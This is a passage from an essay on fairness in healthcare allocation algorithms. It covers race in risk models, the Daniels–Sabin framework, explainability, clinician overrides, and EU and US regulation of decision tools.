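The opposing principle is that institutions should not classify people by race when deciding who gets care. Ladin and colleagues list other objections. A race term can encourage the false belief that races are biologically distinct, and it applies one average adjustment to people whose circumstances differ greatly. It might also damage trust, though they know of no direct evidence that it does. They add that even a clear gain in accuracy may bring little practical benefit when a patient and doctor make a decision together.

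Opinion on using race in predictive models has moved in both directions. In 2020, Paulus and Kent thought it wrong to use race to decide who gets a loan, even if that improved the predictions, and presumed that similar principles applied to rationing health care. Both later joined the 14-member panel that wrote the 2024 guidance, which accepts race in an allocation model if the main purpose is to reduce disparities. Meanwhile, much of medicine has moved away from using race. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist welcomes the new PREVENT heart-risk equations, which leave it out. The equations they replace included race because the best-known earlier model came from the nearly all-white town of Framingham, Massachusetts, and worked poorly for other patients.

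The dispute reached the courts during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the bioethicist John Lantos, New York's guidance said when treatments were scarce that "Non-white race or Hispanic/Latino ethnicity should be considered a risk factor". Lawsuits followed within weeks, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Litigation Challenges Prioritization of Race or Ethnicity in Allocating COVID-19 Therapies*. New York's rule was cruder than the diabetes model because it assigned the same risk factor to everyone who was not white, without estimating how much extra risk each group faced.

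Neither principle gives enough weight to whether a high score raises or lowers a patient's priority. A race term that raises Black patients' predicted risk helps them when the sickest go first. When a score favours long survival after treatment, a term reflecting Black patients' shorter average survival would lower their priority and so count past disadvantage against them. Ladin and colleagues advise considering race separately for models of risk and models of life expectancy. They also warn that adding race makes matters worse when the model predicts the wrong thing. If the care-management software that predicted cost had included race, it would have forecast the lower spending on Black patients more accurately and probably flagged even fewer of them.

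Removing race from a formula needs testing as well. Developers should check the revised formula's calibration in each racial group, and Ladin and colleagues regret that some recent revisions did not report this. Better data could narrow the dispute, since a model that included a patient's housing, income or exposure to pollution would gain less from using race as a stand-in.

Some policies can narrow gaps without classifying patients by race. Persad, in *Allocating Medicine Fairly in an Unfair Pandemic*, suggests limiting age rules that give low priority to preventing early deaths, because members of minorities die young more often. Li's simulation supports this suggestion. Putting the youngest first gave ventilators to 82% of Black patients and 84% of Hispanic patients, compared with 73% of White patients. However, that rule saved fewer lives than the SOFA-based rules, and it would disadvantage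 older patients of every race.

### What emergency-room records can reveal

Most of these measures require knowing who really needed care, and hospitals often don't. Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling (2026), in *Fairness in Healthcare Processes*, examined 413,893 visits to a Boston emergency department, where staff had sorted patients into five levels of urgency. Within each level, they compared how long visits lasted, how often staff repeated steps, how far each visit departed from the usual sequence of steps, and where patients went afterwards.

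Race and gender made little difference. The researchers measured associations with the decision about where patients went next on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). At the three most urgent levels, the association was 0.05 to 0.07 for race, 0.33 to 0.37 for insurance and 0.42 to 0.49 for language.

These figures should be treated with caution because the data did not include patients' existing illnesses, which affect both their insurance and where they go next. The researchers also combined the emergency records with hospital admission records, and kept patients with unknown insurance or language as a separate category. If staff recorded those details mainly for people they admitted, patients who were sent home would be more likely to be listed as "unknown", and the association would be largely an effect of the record-keeping.

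The small figures for race are no more conclusive. Comparing patients within an urgency level assumes the level is correct, but the Kaiser Permanente audit found that staff more often set it too low for Black patients. If a nurse wrongly places a patient in level 4, that patient may get the same treatment as everyone else in level 4, and this comparison would not reveal the error.

### How much of what patients complain about would show up?

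Patients waiting for organs complain that the rules count the wrong things, that they can't find out how the rules work, and that nobody can reconsider the result. Group fairness measures help with part of the first complaint. If a hospital records race, checking a score's calibration by race would show whether it overestimates Black patients' risk of death, as SOFA did.

Comparing predicted and actual deaths by age would show whether the UK liver score's models give youth too much weight. The score's five-year limit on counted survival would pass the same test, because a model can predict a 30-year-old's next five years perfectly and still ignore the decades after them. The American cost software would also have passed, since it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. Ladin and colleagues call this problem label bias and note that the usual measures of performance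 cannot detect it. Finding it requires comparing what the model predicts with what patients need.

These measures capture suffering only if the definition of need includes it. The liver patients who described constant itching, repeated infections and years without work all survived and got a transplant, so they would not appear as errors in a table of false negatives for death on the waiting list.

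Error rates are hard to estimate for rare diagnoses because there are so few patients. If 20 people with an uncommon liver disease needed a transplant within a year and the score missed four of them, the false negative rate would be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. A service could not tell whether the score missed these patients twice as often as everyone else or somewhat less often. Splitting them further by age and sex, as the subgroup penalty in Keya's model requires, would leave two or three people in some groups. The service would learn more from interviewing these patients, or having a doctor review each case, than from another statistic.

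Publishing error rates by group would still be worthwhile. With figures broken down by both diagnosis and age, PSC Support might have questioned the liver service's assurances sooner. But Sarah Meredith could not have learned her own score from those figures, and she would still have had no one to appeal to.

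## What makes the decision procedure fair?

Thoughtful people can study every argument about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev and still disagree about who should get the treatment. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that patients who disagree about the right principle may still be able to agree on how to decide. A patient who is denied the treatment can then accept the result without agreeing with it, provided the people in charge gave reasons she recognises as relevant and would reconsider if she showed that they were wrong. Daniels and Sabin called this accountability for reasonableness. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, places it in the social contract tradition, which holds that anyone who limits a person's freedom owes her a justification she can accept.

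### Four conditions

Under the publicity condition, an institution must make its decisions and its reasons for them publicly accessible. Publishing an allocation algorithm's formula discloses the decision rule but not the reasons for it. The UK liver score's equations show that it counts five years of survival, but a patient also needs to know that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer data, since she can dispute that reason. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, whose work Heinrichs discusses, also argues that institutions should explain in plain language which groups an algorithm will affect. The UK planners had such information before the launch, because their modelling predicted that fewer young people would get a liver within a year.

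The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept when looking for terms they can justify to one another. For an algorithm, this applies to the prediction target, every input and every weight. A hospital can defend offering nurses to the sickest patients, but not choosing patients by predicted cost on the grounds that cost is the easiest thing to find in its files.

Alex Friedman doubts that this condition settles much. Reasonable people disagree about whether to give equal weight to each life, each year of life or each chance of a complete life, and so about whether age is a relevant reason. People who accept age as a reason can disagree just as strongly about how much it should count. This second disagreement is harder to avoid with an algorithm, because a programmer must give age a numerical weight, while a committee can agree that it matters "somewhat".

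Gabriele Badano objects that the condition lets in cost-effectiveness, which adds up health gains regardless of who receives them. He would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were looking for principles that others could not reject. But when several patients need one liver, each has some reason to reject a rule that puts her last. People would have to compare the strength of those objections, and they would disagree about that too.

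The third condition requires ways to challenge a decision and to revise the policy behind it. An appeal can correct a miscoded diagnosis, but changing how much each year of age counts requires revising the policy. The UK liver service gave patients no way to contest their ranking, and its 2025 review proposed creating one.

Heinrichs thinks that a technique called algorithmic recourse could help to measure access to such remedies. Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate what each person would have to do to reverse an algorithm's decision, and how much effort it would take. They call the algorithm fair between groups if the effort is the same. A person refused home care may need only to send in a missing document, but a 30-year-old on the liver transplant list cannot change her age. For someone close to death, the estimate should also include how long the reversal would take.

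The last condition is enforcement, by law or voluntary regulation, to make sure the institution meets the other three. Without it, a company can promise openness and then treat its weights as a trade secret.

### Can a sound process produce an unjust rule?

Heinrichs argues that an institution could meet these conditions and still harm a particular group. His example is an earlier American kidney allocation policy, which aimed to get the most quality-adjusted life years from each kidney. It therefore favoured close tissue matches, which help a transplant last. Most donors were white and tissue types differ between populations, so people of colour received fewer kidneys, although race played no explicit part in the decision. A later policy gave tissue matching less weight, which narrowed the gap but gained fewer years of health.

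The older policy could have passed all four tests. Officials could have published it, heard appeals and let a regulator inspect it. Fair-minded people also accept tissue matching as a reason, since the kidney patients interviewed in the UK and Australia ranked it first. Most of them had no cause to think about who would be disadvantaged by it, but the ethnic minority patients in the British survey gave it almost no weight.

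Daniels and Sabin have a partial reply, because their third condition calls for revising policies in light of new evidence. But someone has to collect that evidence, and outsiders seldom have the access to data that Obermeyer's team had. It is therefore reasonable to add a duty to measure a rule's effects on different groups, as Heinrichs proposes.

He suggests using algorithms as measuring tapes to do this. His example is NarxCare, American software that scores people's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The score depends on how many doctors and pharmacies they use, how far they travel and how they pay. Someone with a serious illness may see several specialists far from home for good medical reasons, and so look like a drug misuser. Researchers have found that such criteria weigh more heavily on women, people of colour, and rural and poorer patients. The software's owners could have found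 this by testing the criteria on past records before doctors began relying on the scores.

People have to judge which differences are unjust, because measurement can't settle that, and Heinrichs doesn't claim it can. Even if they knew exactly how many years of health were lost through the change in kidney policy, and how many more people of colour received a transplant, they would still have to decide whether the exchange was right. The objection is therefore a good reason to amend Daniels and Sabin's approach but not to abandon it. The choice of what to measure also needs scrutiny, as the UK liver service's reassuring monitoring figures showed. Heinrichs thinks the people affected should help to design the measurements.

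### What must a patient be able to understand?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully knowing how it works, and nobody thinks this wrongs their patients, because there is evidence that it works. London therefore thinks it is inconsistent to demand that software developers explain every prediction. He adds that the demand may be harmful, because a model that people can explain may be less accurate.

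Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, reply that allocation is different. They grant that accuracy matters for getting the most good from scarce organs, but argue that a patient who may die because someone else got the liver is entitled to ask why, and that a hospital that can't answer treats her unfairly even if its prediction was right. They worry mainly about neural networks, which can detect complicated patterns linking donor, recipient and survival but don't show how much each fact counted. Even if developers remove ethnicity or occupation from such a model, combinations of other variables may still act as proxies for them.

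The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because "explanation" has at least three meanings. Explaining the model means showing how the software turns blood tests and donor details into a prediction. Publishing the rule means stating what the service is trying to achieve, which facts it uses, and how it turns predictions into offers. Giving a patient the reason for her rank means telling her what determined it and what would have changed it.

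London argues only against explaining the model, not for keeping the rule secret. His argument depends on publishing much of the rule, because nobody can check a prediction's accuracy without knowing what the model predicts and for which patients. His comparison with lithium also doesn't carry over to allocation. A patient who takes lithium doesn't deprive anyone else of treatment, so she has little to ask except whether it works. A liver patient can also ask why five-year survival should decide who gets a liver, and a more accurate model would not answer that question.

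Rueda and colleagues base their case on what a hospital owes to the person it turns down, so their argument requires, above all, the reason for the patient's rank. It is less clear that it requires an explanation of the model. Researchers can often find bias without one. Obermeyer's team found it by comparing scores with patients' health, and researchers found the UK liver score's error about cancer by changing one fact about a simulated patient. Both methods would also work on a neural network.

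A patient can also learn a good deal about her rank, without seeing inside the model, from a calculator that lets her change one fact at a time. She may learn, for example, that she would have ranked higher at 62, but not whether her age is a good reason to rank her lower. If the service doesn't know why the software treats age as it does, it can only tell her that the pattern held in past data. That is a poor answer for a patient who misses out on a liver because of that pattern, and Rueda and colleagues are right that something is missing here.

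How much explainability should count depends on how many more patients die under an explainable rule. In the Bronx simulation of a ventilator shortage, about five more patients died under the simplest rule than under the most complex one. A hospital could reasonably accept the simple rule there, although five more deaths are a serious loss for the sake of clarity. If the difference were 50, the simple rule would be hard to defend.

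Members of the public seem to share London's preference for accuracy over interpretability. Rueda and colleagues cite a study in which people valued both but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted over scarce treatments. In citizens' juries, where members of the public hear evidence before deciding, most jurors also preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, although they preferred explanation in criminal justice. Jurors who are not waiting for a kidney may undervalue an explanation they will never need, but they may be right that most patients would choose a better chance of survival over an explanation.

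Rueda and colleagues don't want to ban opaque algorithms. They find such algorithms less troubling when the software only suggests the order in which patients get intensive-care beds, and they hope developers will produce models that are both accurate and explainable. In the meantime, a service that uses an opaque model should at least publish the rule and give each patient a reason for her rank. Sarah Meredith couldn't get a reason from the NHS, even though statisticians could read the weights in the formula used for her waiting list.

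### When should a clinician overrule the score?

Hospitals often promise that a person makes the final decision. That protects patients when the person knows something the score leaves out, such as a patient's lifelong inability to speak, and has the time and authority to act on it. American exception scores for liver cancer work this way. If doctors need exceptions for most of their patients, as they did for American children under 12, the designers should fix the formula.

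Exceptions can also bring back favouritism unintentionally. Suppose ten patients each have a score of 25, and a review board adds three points for any patient whose doctor makes a case. If two doctors apply, their patients go first, perhaps rightly, but if eight apply, the other two patients end up last because their doctors were too busy or didn't know the procedure. A board can reduce this risk by judging cases without seeing patients' names or hospitals, recording its reasons, and publishing how often it approves requests from each hospital.

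Patients can disagree about whether an override is protection or favouritism. Some British patients with bile duct disease got a liver only because a local doctor could choose them. They might see that as protection, while a sicker patient in another city might call it unfair, and neither view would be obviously wrong.

The power to override a score can also become a formality. In the care-management programme that Obermeyer's team studied, doctors' judgement did little to correct the score's bias. Employees have even less reason to disagree with a prediction if their employer disciplines them for it, as internal documents suggest could happen at naviHealth. A rule that makes reviewers explain why they disagree with a prediction, but not why they agree, has a similar effect.

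A hospital can test whether its reviewers are catching errors. It can record how often they change a result and what happens to those patients afterwards. It can also add a few cases with deliberate errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers may change nothing because the score is excellent, but that would not explain why they missed every planted error.

Human review also works differently for insurers than for organ services. An insurer can let software approve requests and require a clinician to make every refusal, so that most mistakes favour the patient. Medicare's six-state pilot has this requirement, though its contractors still earn more when they refuse requests. A transplant service can't do this, because offering a liver to one patient means withholding it from another. Each override there needs someone to represent the patients who would move down the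 list, because they take no part in the decision.

### How much can patients change?

Forms of patient participation differ greatly in how much power they give patients. In a consultation, a service asks for comments and decides what to do with them. Patients with seats on a committee hear the evidence and can press experts for answers, but experts may outnumber them and usually choose which questions the committee considers. Patients have power over the objective only if their votes help decide what the score should predict or how much weight each factor should get.

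The record on consultation is discouraging. The UK liver service launched its score with the five-year limit despite a patient group's warning. Its 2025 review recommended a new approach to age, but by then press coverage and research had made the problem hard to ignore, so nobody can tell how much the patients' involvement added. The change in the allocation order for children's hearts also followed outside pressure from families and specialists.

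The long revision of the American kidney rules provides better evidence, because public participation exposed flaws that the developers had missed. Researchers also dropped a question about jobs from the British kidney survey after people objected. That changed only a survey, not a policy, but it happened before anyone had fitted a weight, when changes are easy to make.

These few cases, which lack comparisons, suggest that timing and the power to demand an answer matter more than the number of patients consulted. A service could test this by publishing each proposal from patients, with the change that followed or the reason for refusing it. It would also have to seek out patients whom the participating charities don't specifically represent, such as people with alcohol-related liver disease in the UK review.

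### European human rights law

European law regulates how countries allocate organs more than who should get them. Lebret (2023), in *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*, sets out the main rules. The Oviedo Convention is a treaty on human rights and biomedicine from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. An additional protocol on transplantation requires countries to allocate organs under "transparent, objective and duly justified rules according to medical criteria". This is close to Daniels and Sabin's demand for public and relevant reasons. The protocol binds only countries that have ratified it, and the UK has not.

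The European Convention on Human Rights binds the UK. It contains no right to health as such, but the European Court of Human Rights has protected health as part of private life. The court gives governments wide latitude over scarce resources. In *Pentiacova and others v. Moldova*, dialysis patients complained about poor funding and unpaid travel costs, and the court declared their complaint inadmissible.

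Patients have stronger legal grounds when they can show discrimination. European law prohibits direct discrimination, which treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination does not require intent, so a patient could challenge a biased model without proving that its developers meant harm. The institution can defend the rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

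A 30-year-old on the UK liver list would probably find such a case hard to win. Lebret notes that the Strasbourg court examines differences in treatment based on age less strictly than those based on sex or race. The liver service could argue that it aims to reduce deaths. Her best argument would be that the weight given to youth is disproportionate, because the service might have achieved much the same result with less. A patient alleging direct ethnic discrimination would have a better chance before the EU's court in Luxembourg, which usually accepts no justification for it.

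A learned model may disadvantage people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as being young, female and poor, without clearly disadvantaging young people, women or poor people in general. Neither court has formally recognised this kind of "intersectional" discrimination.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including emergency patient triage systems and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, or to reduce or withdraw those services. A European version of the Arkansas home-care programme would be an obvious candidate. The Act's high-risk list doesn't name organ allocation, and lawyers could argue about whether ranking patients already on a waiting list counts as deciding their eligibility.

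Under the Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Overseers must be able to override the system, and the Act includes a warning against relying on it too readily. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is closer to a reason for the patient's own rank than to an account of how the model works.

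Most of this does not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a 2026 amendment gave operators of the listed systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, but left their duties unchanged. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI have applied since August 2026, but they don't require a hospital to disclose how it ranks its patients. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so patients presumably can't rely on it before the extended deadline.

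Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original law demanded too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed those demands. The delay is a loss for a patient who faces an automated triage system next year. The Act also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably excludes points schemes like the one for UK kidneys, however unfair their weights might be.

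### The American rule on decision tools

The American rule is broader in this respect. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, and covers any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decisions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024). This includes paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. It also includes eligibility tools and software that insurers use to manage how much care patients receive, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

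Organisations must not use these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. A hospital would have to examine a mortality model that uses age, for example. But the duty to search does not cover a tool that uses none of the listed characteristics, even if it uses postcode or past spending as a proxy for race. The general ban still applies to that tool, though someone would first have to notice the problem.

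The rule remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the other provisions stand. Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology observed in 2025 that a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions unclear. The department can order an organisation to correct discrimination and can begin to cut off its federal funding. Patients can also sue, but the lawsuits over nH Predict rely on contract promises instead of this rule.

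Hospitals will soon find it harder to comply with the rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software had been required to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, including its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels and argued that they could reveal possible bias.

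*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government removed the requirement in October 2026. The change is part of a wider rule that ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies as a way to reduce burdens on developers and encourage innovation. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. Hospitals will still have to look for tools that use age, sex or disability, but software companies will no longer have to supply the model cards. A hospital that is a big enough customer can make the information a condition of buying the software.
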